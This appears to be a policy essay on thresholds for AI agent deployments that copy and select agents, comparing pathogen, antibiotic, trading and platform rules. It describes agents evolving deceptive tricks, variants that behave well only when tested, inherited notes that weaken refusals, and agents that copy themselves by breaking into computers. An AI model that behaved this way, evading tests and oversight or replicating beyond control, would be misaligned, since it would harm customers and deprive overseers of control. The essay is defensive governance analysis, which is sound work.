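In 2011, scientists announced that two teams had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In nature, H5N1 infected people occasionally but didn't spread efficiently from person to person. One team, in Rotterdam, started with a virus that would have shown no airborne spread in a test. The team changed some of its genes, then infected one ferret after another, so that selection favored the variants that grew best in ferrets.

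Researchers voluntarily halted their H5N1 work until early 2013 (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). Since then, the US government has repeatedly changed the conditions that trigger extra oversight. *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes most of these changes.

| Policy | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 policies | One of 15 listed agents and toxins, plus one of seven experimental effects | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
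| October 2014 pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful | No funding during the pause |
| 2017 guidance | Work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential | Review before funding |
| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents, plus pathogens likely to gain pandemic potential | Review before funding |
| July 2026 policy | Any biological agent, if the work risks one of seven outcomes and serious harm to society | No federal funding |

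A list of agents is easy to check, but it covers only those that already exist. The ferret experiments worried people because of what the virus might become, so the later rules put more weight on an experiment's expected result.

Expected results are harder to judge. The 2017 guidance applied to work "reasonably anticipated" to produce an enhanced pathogen, but auditors complained in 2023 that nobody had defined the phrase, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the health department's preparedness agency, lists only four projects that the department reviewed. The reviewers accepted two with changes and rejected the enhanced-pathogen parts of the other two. Over much the same period, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the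 15 listed agents and toxins.

*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024) describes the 2024 policy as broader, though narrower than an earlier proposal. Agencies had until May 2025 to prepare for it. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Reason (2025) reported that the order called for new restrictions within months, but that its deadlines passed without any.

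The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026 and describes it as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Its seven outcomes, which include greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment, closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but it no longer lists agents. Work that might lead to one of these outcomes needs a recommendation from an independent review body before it can get federal money. Scientists must also keep checking after they start. If a project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

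The ban is official, but the agency guidance and review body needed to carry it out are still missing. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until NIH sets its own requirements. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's regulatory news page, *Immediate*, still told institutions to watch for agency guidance. The review body was due by 18 October, but in early December ASPR was still promising details later. The older rules on handling especially dangerous agents remain in force. Stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would require a new law.

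It is hard to say whether this oversight has prevented any accidents. In the literature it reviewed, GAO found no outbreak definitively caused by this kind of research. That is weak evidence that the rules work, because such accidents would probably be rare even without them, and because one of the eight experts GAO interviewed believes this research caused COVID-19.

The drawbacks are easier to see. About half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the new policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). A trigger that covers any agent and any of seven outcomes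 catches more risky research, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

### Antibiotics

Antibiotic stewardship limits which antibiotics doctors use, and for how long, because using them selects for resistant bacteria. A drug that is safe and cures nearly every patient can still stop working because of widespread use. The World Health Organization therefore sorts antibiotics into three groups, Access, Watch and Reserve, partly by how likely they are to promote resistance. Hospitals often require a specialist's approval for the drugs they most want to protect.

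One of the clearest successes involves *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that causes gut infections, often after antibiotic treatment. From about 2006, English hospitals sharply reduced their use of fluoroquinolones, a common class of antibiotics, and improved hygiene. In Oxfordshire, the share of infections involving fluoroquinolone-resistant strains fell from about 67% in September 2006 to about 3% in February 2013 (Dingle et al., 2017).

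Infections with resistant strains dropped by about 48% a year, while infections with susceptible strains hardly changed. If there are 67 resistant and 33 susceptible cases at the start, and susceptible cases grow by 2% a year, about 1 resistant and 37 susceptible cases remain after just under six and a half years. Better cleaning should have reduced both kinds, so the change in prescribing is the more likely explanation. The study was observational and can't rule out every alternative, but few studies of selection outside a laboratory separate two explanations this well.

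Resistance does not always fall when doctors prescribe an antibiotic less. British doctors wrote about 320,000 prescriptions for sulphonamides, an older class of antibiotics, in 1991 and only about 7,000 in 1999. Virve Enne and colleagues (2001) tested *E. coli* from a London hospital and found that resistance rose from 40% to 46% over the same period. The resistance genes often sit on the same mobile pieces of DNA as genes for resistance to other drugs that doctors were still prescribing, so use of those drugs could also favour sulphonamide resistance. Traits hitchhiked in much the same way in Soubki and colleagues' experiments.

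Removing the pressure that made a trait common doesn't necessarily make it rare. Suppose 90% of the marketing firm's copies hide the cancel button, and the firm changes its Friday script to reward customer ratings instead of income. If copies that hide the button now leave 1% fewer copies than the others, their share will take about 437 Fridays, more than eight years, to fall to 10%. If hiding the button makes no difference to ratings, their share may never fall. A rule that only ended the selection would leave the firm with nearly the same agents.

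### Financial markets

Financial regulators can stop a whole market without working out which program is at fault. US stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under current rules, except late in the afternoon, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. At any hour, a 20% fall stops trading for the rest of the day. The rules use price as the trigger because a market can fall even when every program is following its instructions correctly.

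Faulty software can do damage even if it has no capability that anyone would have thought to test for. On 1 August 2012, obsolete code on one of the trading firm Knight Capital's eight servers began sending orders, because the firm had installed new software on the other seven and missed that one. Knight lost more than $460 million, most of it from about 45 minutes of trading.

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, cover any program that decides details of an order, such as its timing or price, with little or no human involvement. A firm must test its programs before use, cap the size and price of orders, and monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. It also needs a "kill" function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. A firm that sends an average of at least two messages a second about one financial instrument, or four a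 second across a trading venue, can come under stricter rules for high-frequency trading. None of these conditions depends on whether the program uses machine learning.

The evidence on trading halts is mixed. A five-second pause in futures trading helped end the flash crash of 2010. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, American circuit breakers stopped trading on four days. The market reopened each time, but no one knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

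China's stock market circuit breaker failed within a week. From the start of January 2016, a 5% fall in a leading share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall stopped it for the day. After a 5% fall, a further drop of two percentage points would leave investors unable to sell for the rest of the day, so they had a strong reason to sell quickly. On 7 January, trading ended for the day less than half an hour after the market opened, and regulators suspended the scheme that evening. People who can see a threshold approaching will change their behaviour, so a badly placed threshold can cause the event it was meant to prevent.

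Limits inside firms have a better documented, though imperfect, record. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million for weak controls. Even so, the layers of control stopped more than 99% of the mistaken order from reaching the market.

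### Online platforms

On a social media platform, selection acts on posts. A recommender system shows people more of whatever holds their attention, and creators then copy what did well. A moderator who checks posts one by one can remove the illegal ones but will miss the effect of showing a teenager a thousand lawful videos about dieting.

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These platforms must assess "systemic" risks every year, including risks to minors, public health and elections, and must consider how their recommender systems contribute. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Outside auditors check their compliance, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

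Companies dispute user numbers, which makes them a harder trigger to apply than they look. The fashion retailer Zalando argued that only about 30 million of its users should count, because the rest hadn't bought from outside sellers on its site. The EU's General Court ruled in September 2025 that Zalando couldn't tell which users had seen those sellers' products, so the European Commission could count all 83 million. Zalando's poor records counted against it, which gives other companies a reason to keep better ones.

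The duty to assess new features has had one quick success. In April 2024, TikTok launched a scheme in France and Spain that gave people points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The Commission opened a case on 22 April, saying that TikTok hadn't assessed the risk of addiction, especially for children, before launching it. The Commission didn't have to prove that anyone had become addicted. TikTok suspended the scheme two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment not to bring it back in the EU.

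It is much less clear whether the yearly assessments make recommender systems safer. Platforms write the assessments themselves. When they published the first round in late 2024, civil society groups complained that the assessments included too few measurements and said too little about platform design. Since October 2025, vetted independent researchers have been able to request internal data, which could eventually provide a better answer.

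### Who can see the population and stop it?

The comparison with pathogen research holds best for the ferret experiments. Selection gave a lineage of viruses a trait that its ancestor lacked, and only a rule about the expected result would have caught it beforehand. But scientists who want federal money have to describe an experiment before starting it, and the government can refuse to fund it. Companies don't apply for a grant before starting a thousand copies of a sales agent. Harm at the marketing firm is also much easier to reverse than harm from the release of a contagious virus, so an outright ban would be hard to justify there. The duty to stop and report an unexpected result would transfer more easily, since it applies when the trait appears, whether or not anyone predicted it.

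Thousands of doctors prescribe antibiotics in ways that are reasonable for each patient, but together their decisions select for resistant bacteria. Firms that rank their agents by income could likewise select for traits that no firm wants. Resistance is much easier to observe than changes in AI agents, because hospital laboratories routinely test bacteria from patients, while no comparable network samples deployed agents and checks how their notes are changing. However, selection among AI agents is easier to reverse. Doctors can't return bacteria to an earlier state, but a firm that still controls its agents can restore a clean copy in minutes, as long as it kept one and can tell that it is clean.

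Trading programs are the closest comparison for AI systems that are simple, fast and dangerous mainly in combination. A circuit breaker can halt trading on an exchange because the exchange receives every order sent to it and can refuse them all at once. A similar control may be possible for some AI agents, for example if they all sell through one marketplace. But an agent that sends emails, rents servers and takes payments uses several companies' services. None of those companies sees enough to know that a population of agents is growing, and none can halt the whole population.

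A large platform can also observe and control its own feedback loop, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. The Digital Services Act depends on such an operator, so it offers little help with open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Its threshold of 45 million users is also much too high for the marketing firm, whose thousand agents could mistreat every customer while reaching far fewer people.

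The marketing firm can monitor and stop its agents inside the company about as well as an exchange can monitor and stop trading. But an exchange loses business if traders stop trusting its prices, whereas the firm earns more as the trick spreads, at least until customers or regulators notice.

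## How could a threshold on deployment dynamics be written?

A rule that covered the marketing firm would have to describe the firm's deployment in terms an inspector could check. Two groups of scientists have proposed what such a rule should contain, but neither has given numbers.

### Three places to break the loop

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose in their abstract on The Living Library to "gate replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and reshape selection pressures". Each measure acts on a different part of evolution. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a news summary of their paper, explains what each would involve.

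Gating replication means requiring a person's approval before a system deploys or hosts itself. An inspector could check this by comparing the list of approvals with the list of running copies. The marketing firm's script starts a hundred copies every Friday without anyone's approval. An employee given an hour to approve them would have 36 seconds for each, so the rule would also need to specify what the approver must read.

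Treating variants as genetic material means recording where adapters and merges came from and reviewing them before reuse. A merge combines the weights of several models. If somebody finds a fault in one adapter, the records show which other systems inherited it. The marketing firm's agents use neither adapters nor merges, so their records would have to cover notes and tools.

The three authors would reshape selection partly by testing for deception often enough to put deceptive agents at a disadvantage. This works only if agents that fail the test are copied less. To hold back variant B, the firm would have to catch and delete at least a third of the Bs in each generation. The test would also select for agents that can recognise it. If a few Bs behave well only when they are being tested, they keep their whole advantage and soon replace the other Bs. Cicala and colleagues' 32-byte programs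 similarly evolved to stop early only during the test. The firm could instead subtract refunds and complaints from each agent's income. Agents would then have no separate test to recognise, but they could gain by making it hard to complain.

### Rana and Singh's five properties

Rana and Singh start from the same paper but want regulators to decide first whether a deployment contains a working evolutionary loop. Their assessment covers five properties. They don't specify what would prove that a deployment has each one, but the table lists possible evidence an inspector could ask for.

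| Property | Evidence for it | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or creation of instances | Logs of copies that no person started | Staff starting ten servers |
| Inheritance | New copies behave differently because of notes, tools, adapters or code from earlier ones | An archive that no copy ever loads |
| Variation | Agents rewrite their instructions or write tools, or somebody fine-tunes or merges models | Replies that differ in wording |
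| Selection | Copies with more income, engagement or test passes last longer or leave more copies | A chart of scores that decides nothing |
| Access to the outside world | Working passwords for a browser, cloud account, robot or company system | A tool that staff have switched off |

Inheritance is the easiest of these to test by experiment, because an assessor can run the same agent with and without its inherited notes. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* with a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model. The agent worked through a coding benchmark three times and wrote down strategies from its past attempts. With the same weights, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Some of the drop in refusals might come from having any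 long coding advice in the prompt, but an inspector would want to know about the drop either way.

An assessor who only counts differences between parents and offspring can overestimate variation, because some differences can't be passed on. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built tiny models that reproduce by reciting a program. Running the program trains a new model to recite it, and any mistakes in the recitation are mutations. Over three generations, 17 of 60 offspring contained mistakes, and none of the 17 could reproduce. Hintze then added to the program about a thousand bytes of comments, which computers ignore. Mistakes in the comments did no damage, and one was passed on to all 20 of a mutant's offspring.

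Exact copies of a weights file can't evolve, as Hintze also points out, so replication alone shouldn't count as an evolutionary loop. But agents that copy their weights exactly could still count as one if they also pass on notes they have rewritten.

Rana and Singh add two requirements to the assessment. One would have developers of "high-impact agentic systems" keep lineage records of system prompts, memory, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) already has developers keep documents for at least ten years, including a description of how a model fits into larger systems, but it covers only models with systemic risk and only what the developer knows. The marketing firm could easily store the records. If each agent's notes and tools take up 50 kilobytes, weekly snapshots of a thousand agents come to 2.6 gigabytes a year.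 But somebody would have to read enough of the 52,000 snapshots to notice a trick spreading.

The other requirement is a set of conditions for release:

- agents can't acquire cloud computing by themselves
- agents can't deploy themselves without supervision
- each variant carries a digital signature, and the developer can revoke it
- agents run in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach
- somebody independent logs high-risk uses of tools
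- the developer tests, to a plan fixed in advance, whether agents still accept being shut down in unfamiliar conditions

Rana and Singh call these thresholds, but most are safeguards that a developer either has or lacks. They also don't define "high-impact". If it means highly capable, the marketing firm's small model is again exempt.

### Six things to measure

A list of properties shows whether selection is possible, but a threshold also needs a measure of how strong the selection is. Six indicators would cover most of what matters.

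A threshold on the reproduction number, the obvious measure, can miss selection among copies. The marketing firm deletes a hundred copies and makes a hundred every week, so its reproduction number is exactly one however fast the trick spreads. An inspector would have to compare how many copies each variant leaves, and test variants together as well as separately. In a simulation by Cadotte, two lineages each shrank by about 97% over twelve generations when alone, but grew nearly twentyfold when they could help each other reproduce.

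The share of copies authorised by a person measures human control, which Boudry treats as crucial in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). But authorisation is hard to define. The marketing firm could report 100%, because its staff wrote the script, or 0%, because nobody looked at the copies. A useful definition would count a copy as authorised only if somebody had access to what it inherited and could have refused the copy. Even a true 100% wouldn't prove that the copies are safe, since Müller and colleagues expect people who judge a system by its outward behaviour to miss rare failures.

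Persistence measures how long an inherited change lasts. A developer could put a harmless marker phrase in one agent's notes and count how many of its descendants still carry it. If the phrase has a 90% chance of surviving each round of copying, it has about a 19% chance of lasting through sixteen rounds along any one line of descent. At 99% per round, the chance is about 85%.

Update frequency determines how quickly a variant can spread. Lo and Zhao count each cycle of improving a model or agent as one generation, such as the marketing firm's Friday update or a new release at OpenAI. Suppose a variant starts at 1% of the population, and each copy of it produces w times as many copies per generation as a copy of any other variant. It reaches half the population after ln 99 / ln w generations.

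| Copies left for each copy of the others (w) | Generations to reach half | With weekly copying | With hourly copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11 | 11 weeks | 11 hours |
| 1.1 | 48 | 11 months | 2 days |
| 1.05 | 94 | 1.8 years | 4 days |
| 1.01 | 462 | 8.9 years | 19 days |

Monthly tests of behaviour would give the marketing firm two or three chances to catch even the fastest of these variants before it made up half of the copies. If the firm ran its script every hour, any of the four could reach that share between tests. A threshold could therefore limit the number of generations between tests, without anyone having to decide how many copies are dangerous.

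An assessor can learn part of what the score rewards by reading the code that ranks the copies. An assessor can also measure it, as Soubki and colleagues did in training, by checking whether outputs with a bad trait score higher than the rest. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent whose memory linked refunds with good feedback, so it began offering refunds that nobody had asked for. They also describe a medical agent that had learned to reassure people and suggested deep breathing to somebody who had been shot. Comparing scores can detect such traits only if somebody thought to look for them.

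The number of running instances is the easiest indicator to define badly. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count an agent and its internal helpers as one unit if they act as one system, and count a new copy only once it is active and can help add more. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked out a similar trigger, based on how many people use a model, in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, written for the EU's Joint Research Centre. They suggest that companies above a certain size report monthly user numbers, which they can check fairly easily. User numbers wouldn't reveal a thousand agents competing inside one firm, but the proposal shows that a deployment figure can be simple enough to report.

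| Indicator | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number, by variant | An estimate in a sandbox, without real customers or defenders | Measurable where the developer sees every copy |
| Share of copies authorised by a person | The planned approval process | The actual share, from logs |
| Persistence of inherited changes | Measurable with marker phrases and by removing notes | Measurable with lineage records |
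| Update frequency | The planned schedule | The actual schedule, including changes that agents make |
| What the score rewards | The ranking rule, and its link with known bad traits | New traits that turn out to score well |
| Number of running instances | A planned maximum | The actual number, except for models people run themselves |

When people download and modify a model, some of its lineage remains visible. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the descriptions attached to them. Models from the same family tended to resemble each other. Changes were fast and tended to go in the same direction, so two models made from the same parent were often more alike than either was to the parent. Such records cover published models, but not the private notes of an agent built on one.

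### One small model in three deployments

Suppose three companies use the same small model, which has 8 billion parameters. A bank uses it for a support assistant with fixed instructions and no memory. A software company uses it for coding agents. An agent with a large task can start copies of itself that inherit its notes and tools, and the copies can rewrite these and start more copies. A third company uses it to run 5,000 companion chat characters. Every night, a script retires the characters that held users' attention for the least time and creates new ones by combining and rewriting the profiles of the most popular.

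| Property | Support assistant | Coding agents | Companion characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Inheritance | No | Yes, notes and tools | Yes, profiles |
| Variation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Selection | No | Disputed | Yes, engagement |
| Outside access | No | Yes, code and cloud servers | Disputed |

The bank's entry for replication is in dispute because its cloud provider automatically starts more copies at busy times. This is literally autonomous creation of instances, but the copies are exact and are shut down when the queue shortens, so nothing can evolve.

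Two judges could disagree about whether the coding agents are under selection, because nobody scores the agents. Suppose one agent's notes include advice to split every task into ten, and another's include advice to split every task in two. If every copy follows the advice it inherited, three rounds of splitting produce 1,000 copies from the first agent and eight from the second. The advice to split into ten spreads because it causes copying, whether or not it produces better software. A judge who looked only for a ranking would miss this selection.

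The companion characters can't start copies of themselves, since the company's script does that, and they can't use a browser or a cloud account. But they talk to a great many people, and some users of GPT-4o posted and pasted prompts that recreated a chatbot persona elsewhere. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether contact with people counts as outside access.

These disputes would matter a great deal if every property carried equal weight. If the threshold required all five, it could miss the companions, even though selecting for engagement is worrying. If any one were enough, a judge could flag the bank for its automatic scaling alone. A better rule would require copying of any kind, plus inheritance, variation and selection, since evolution needs all three. The strictness of the safeguards would then depend on who controls the copying and what the agents can reach.

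Judges would still disagree sometimes. If two judges agree on each property 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent across properties, they agree on all five 59% of the time. Published examples, like the bank's automatic scaling, would probably reduce disagreement more than longer definitions would.

| Safeguard | Support assistant | Coding agents | Companion characters |
|---|---|---|---|
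| Lineage records | None needed | Notes, tools and family tree | Profiles and ranking rule |
| Limits on acquiring servers and self-deployment | Already met | A cap on copies and spending, with a person approving more | Already met |
| Signed, revocable variants | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox and independent logs of tool use | Not needed | Yes | Little to log |
| Shutdown tests | An ordinary off switch | Yes, for every descendant | An ordinary off switch |
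| A change in what is rewarded | Not needed | Reward finished work, not copying | Yes |

Rana and Singh's release conditions suit the coding agents well. Tool use by these agents can go wrong even without an attacker, since Shao and colleagues found that agents that wrote and reused their own tools created tools with potential security flaws in more than 76% of cases. The same conditions would do little for the companion characters, because the company could sign every profile and keep perfect logs while the script still selected characters that keep lonely people talking all night. For that deployment, the most useful measure is Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's proposal to change the selection pressure, for example by ranking characters on what users think of them a month later.

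### Four rules compared

A frontier safety policy could require safeguards based on a capability threshold alone, a deployment dynamics threshold alone, or whichever of the two is crossed first. It could also use a grid, in which stronger dynamics lower the capability level that triggers safeguards.

The EU's AI Act already has a kind of rule that either of two conditions can trigger. Article 51, as reproduced by the compliance company Prighter, covers a model if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it.

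The grid could look like this:

| | Fixed copies | Selection, with a person approving each version | Automatic selection | Agents that copy themselves and have outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | None | Records | Records and repeated behaviour tests | The same, plus limits on copying and spending |
| Model just under a capability threshold | None | Records and repeated behaviour tests | Full capability safeguards | Full safeguards, plus limits on copying |
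| Model over a capability threshold | Full safeguards | Full safeguards | Full safeguards and repeated behaviour tests | Full safeguards, and no self-copying |

We need a harmless deployment that evolves to test the rules for false alarms. Hintze notes that planners often use evolutionary algorithms to improve bus schedules. Suppose a transport company lets a small model rewrite its own instructions for drawing up timetables, keeps the versions that give passengers the shortest waits, and has a planner approve each version. This deployment has inheritance, variation and selection, but is unlikely to cause anything worse than late buses.

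| Deployment | Needs safeguards? | Capability alone | Dynamics alone | Either one | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | No | None | None | None | None |
| Bus timetables | No | None | False alarm | False alarm | Records only |
| Companion characters | Yes | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Coding agents | Yes | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Model able to help make weapons, in one fixed copy | Yes | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
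| Model just under a capability threshold, under automatic selection | Yes, full ones | Missed | Too little | Too little | Caught |

A threshold based on capability alone produces few false alarms. The closest case is a strong model on a sealed computer with trusted staff, and even then somebody might steal the weights. But this threshold misses the companions and the coding agents, no matter how many copies run or how their behaviour changes.

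A rule based on dynamics alone is the worst of the four, because it lets through a single fixed copy of a model that can help make weapons. It would also raise many false alarms, since harmless deployments far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 50 of 10,000 deployments need safeguards, and the rule catches 45 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would then flag about 540 deployments, and only about one in twelve of those would need safeguards.

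The "either one" rule fixes the worst misses but keeps the false alarms. Those are tolerable if the first consequence is minor, such as keeping records, but not if it is a halt. The two triggers should also lead to different safeguards, since stronger protection against theft of the weights would do nothing for users of the companion characters. Röttger and colleagues make a similar point about widely used models, whose biases add up across millions of ordinary conversations. They argue that reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes, that its harms are almost certainly happening already, and that companies need different methods to find and reduce them.

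The case for a grid is that capability and dynamics can make each other more dangerous. Hammond and colleagues say that many of the risks from groups of AI agents also apply to simpler systems, but are most severe with autonomous and powerful ones. Crawley and Tanaka model one such interaction mathematically. Their agents work together to break into computers and run more agents there. In each period, some agents are lost, and a successful break-in adds new agents in proportion to the group's size. The population grows if the chance of success is above a critical level, and larger groups succeed more often. In their example, the critical level is 20%. A group of 16 agents succeeds only 10% of the time, so it shrinks, and a group needs about 463 agents to reach 20%.

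In this model, if p is the success rate of a group of 16, the critical number of agents is

16 × ((1 − p) / (1 − 0.2))^(1/β)

Here β measures how much a larger group helps, and Crawley and Tanaka set it at 0.035. Changing only p gives the following results.

| Success rate of 16 agents | Agents needed for growth |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2,170 |
| 10% | 463 |
| 15% | 90 |
| 20% | 16 |

A fairly small gain in capability therefore greatly reduces the safe number of agents. If real agents behave at all like this, a fixed limit of 400 agents would be reasonable for one generation of a model and far too high for the next. The table would also support a grid with a sloping boundary, where the permitted population falls as capability rises.

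With a grid, assessors rank levels of weapons knowledge and copying rates separately, so they don't have to measure both on the same scale. But a grid requires more judgements than the other rules, including how far below a capability threshold a model is. It can also still miss cases near its internal boundaries. For example, a model just under the capability threshold, in a deployment just under the dynamics threshold, would fall in the middle row, but whether that triggered anything would depend on where the designers had set the column boundaries.

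### Does anybody know a dangerous number?

Nobody has found a reproduction number, a copying rate or a population size at which deployed AI agents become dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes deployments with several agents as a distinct kind of complexity that current frameworks "are only beginning to address". Crawley and Tanaka say their model can't show whether any existing population is near a threshold. In their example, doubling β from 0.035 to 0.07 would lower the critical number from 463 to 86, and a test of 16 agents alone couldn't tell the two cases apart. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents.

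This objection is strong against a limit such as "no more than 500 agents", or any threshold that would halt a product, but weaker against a rule that only requires a closer look. The EU chose 10^25 operations and 45 million users as workable thresholds, without evidence that danger begins there. Some of Rana and Singh's conditions, such as whether an agent can rent servers by itself, need no estimate because the permitted amount is zero. Once a company has decided how much misbehaviour it will accept, it can calculate the longest permitted time between tests from the speed of copying and the advantage of the fastest likely variant.

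A reproduction number of one looks like a natural limit for copies outside human control, but it would have to apply to the whole population, including new arrivals.

Better numbers would have to come from experiments. Crawley and Tanaka suggest "population pacing", in which developers increase the number of agents step by step in a controlled setting and measure how much more the group can do at each step. Developers would repeat this for every new generation of models. The tests would be expensive, but a developer planning to run 10,000 agents can probably afford to test more than 16.

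### Why not estimate the risk directly?

If a developer could estimate the likely harm accurately, it could apply safeguards whenever the estimate was too high and would not need a separate threshold on deployment dynamics.

Developers already do something similar after they assess a model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes two kinds of threshold that companies apply in order. They first ask whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, they ask whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Meta's framework, for example, rates a model as moderate, high or critical according to what it could do in the planned deployment, such as a limited release or a release of the weights. A company could add copying, inheritance and selection to that second assessment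 without creating another threshold.

But the marketing firm's model would never reach the second assessment, because it has no capability that triggers the first. A short test for inheritance, variation and selection could trigger the risk estimate instead. Used this way, the dynamics gate would lead to a risk estimate, not replace it.

The estimates are also rough. The Frontier Model Forum says they are more qualitative than those in fields such as nuclear engineering, and that the numbers often come from experts' opinions instead of records of past failures. It also warns of "risk creep", where the total risk keeps growing because many models each add a little without crossing a threshold.

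Selection makes an estimate of misbehaviour at launch especially unreliable. Variant B's spread raised average misbehaviour about sixteenfold in twenty generations, so an estimate based on even a perfect first-day measurement would have been far too low within five months. To make a better estimate, an assessor would need to know how often the firm copies its agents, what the copies inherit and which of them earn the most.

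## Who could enforce such a threshold, and what could go wrong?

The companies that hold most of the evidence about what happens to AI agents after deployment have never written a frontier safety policy. The marketing firm, for example, knows which agents it copies and why, but the small model's developer may know only that one customer uses the model heavily, and the European Commission may not know the firm exists.

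### Who can see and stop what

Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, point out that selection acts at several stages of an AI system's life. A developer may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement and attackers for offensive skill. Boudry argues that all of this still counts as breeding. If so, enforcement is easier, because there is someone to hold responsible at each stage.

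| Who | Selection it controls | What it can stop | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Which versions it trains further and releases | Its own releases, and accounts that use the model on its servers | Customers' ranking rules and income, and what people do with downloaded weights |
| Firm that deploys agents | Which agents it copies and deletes | All its own copies | Hidden faults from training, and the same trick at other firms |
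| Site that hosts open-weight models | Which models it lists and recommends | New downloads from the site | Private changes after download |
| Cloud provider | Which copies keep running on rented servers | Accounts and servers | Why a copy started, and what it inherited |
| Agent marketplace | Which agents buyers see first | Listings and payments | Sales elsewhere, and agents' notes |
| Network operator | Which infected devices stay online | Connections | Encrypted content, and differences between variants |
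| Regulator | What companies may reward, through bans and fines | Whatever the law lets it order | Nearly everything, until somebody reports it |

The firm that ranks the agents should have most of the responsibility, because only it can see both what the agents inherit and what gets them copied, and it can change the script in minutes. But it profits from the trick, so someone else has to be able to check the firm.

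If the marketing firm uses the model on the developer's servers, the developer could detect the selection without seeing the script, because each agent's notes reach the model as part of its prompt. Every Friday, a hundred sets of notes would disappear from the logs and another hundred would start to appear twice. A simple program could look for that pattern, but a developer that has promised not to keep customers' prompts would have no logs of them to search.

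A cloud provider would have trouble telling whether a new server was started because a bank's website is busy or because an agent has copied itself, unless it asks who requested the server.

Among outsiders, a marketplace is probably in the best position to enforce such a threshold. It sees refunds and complaints about agents from many firms, so it could notice a trick spreading among them. It could also make the trick less profitable for everyone by ranking agents with many refunds lower. However, a marketplace that takes a share of each sale also earns more when the trick works.

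Responsibility is hardest to assign when systems from several firms cause harm together, as the petrol stations' pricing programs did. Hammond and colleagues list liability for such harms among the problems governments still have to solve.

### Why open-weight models are the hard case

In March 2023, somebody put the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on a file-sharing network, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies remained easy to find. A developer that releases weights on purpose can't recall the copies either, and it doesn't see how people fine-tune them, what notes they attach or which versions they keep.

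Revocable signatures, one of Rana and Singh's conditions for release, would help only a little. Revocation works only on machines that check for it, and anyone who runs the model at home can remove the check.

A licence can set conditions on deployment. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and another developer's licence could forbid unattended copying. Such a ban might deter established companies, but the developer would still have to discover each breach, and criminals would ignore the licence.

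The developer of a highly capable model can avoid the problem by keeping the weights private, and capability thresholds give it a reason to do so. A weak model crosses no capability threshold, so these thresholds give its developer no reason to withhold the weights. A dynamics threshold wouldn't be triggered at release either, because other people create the relevant conditions later.

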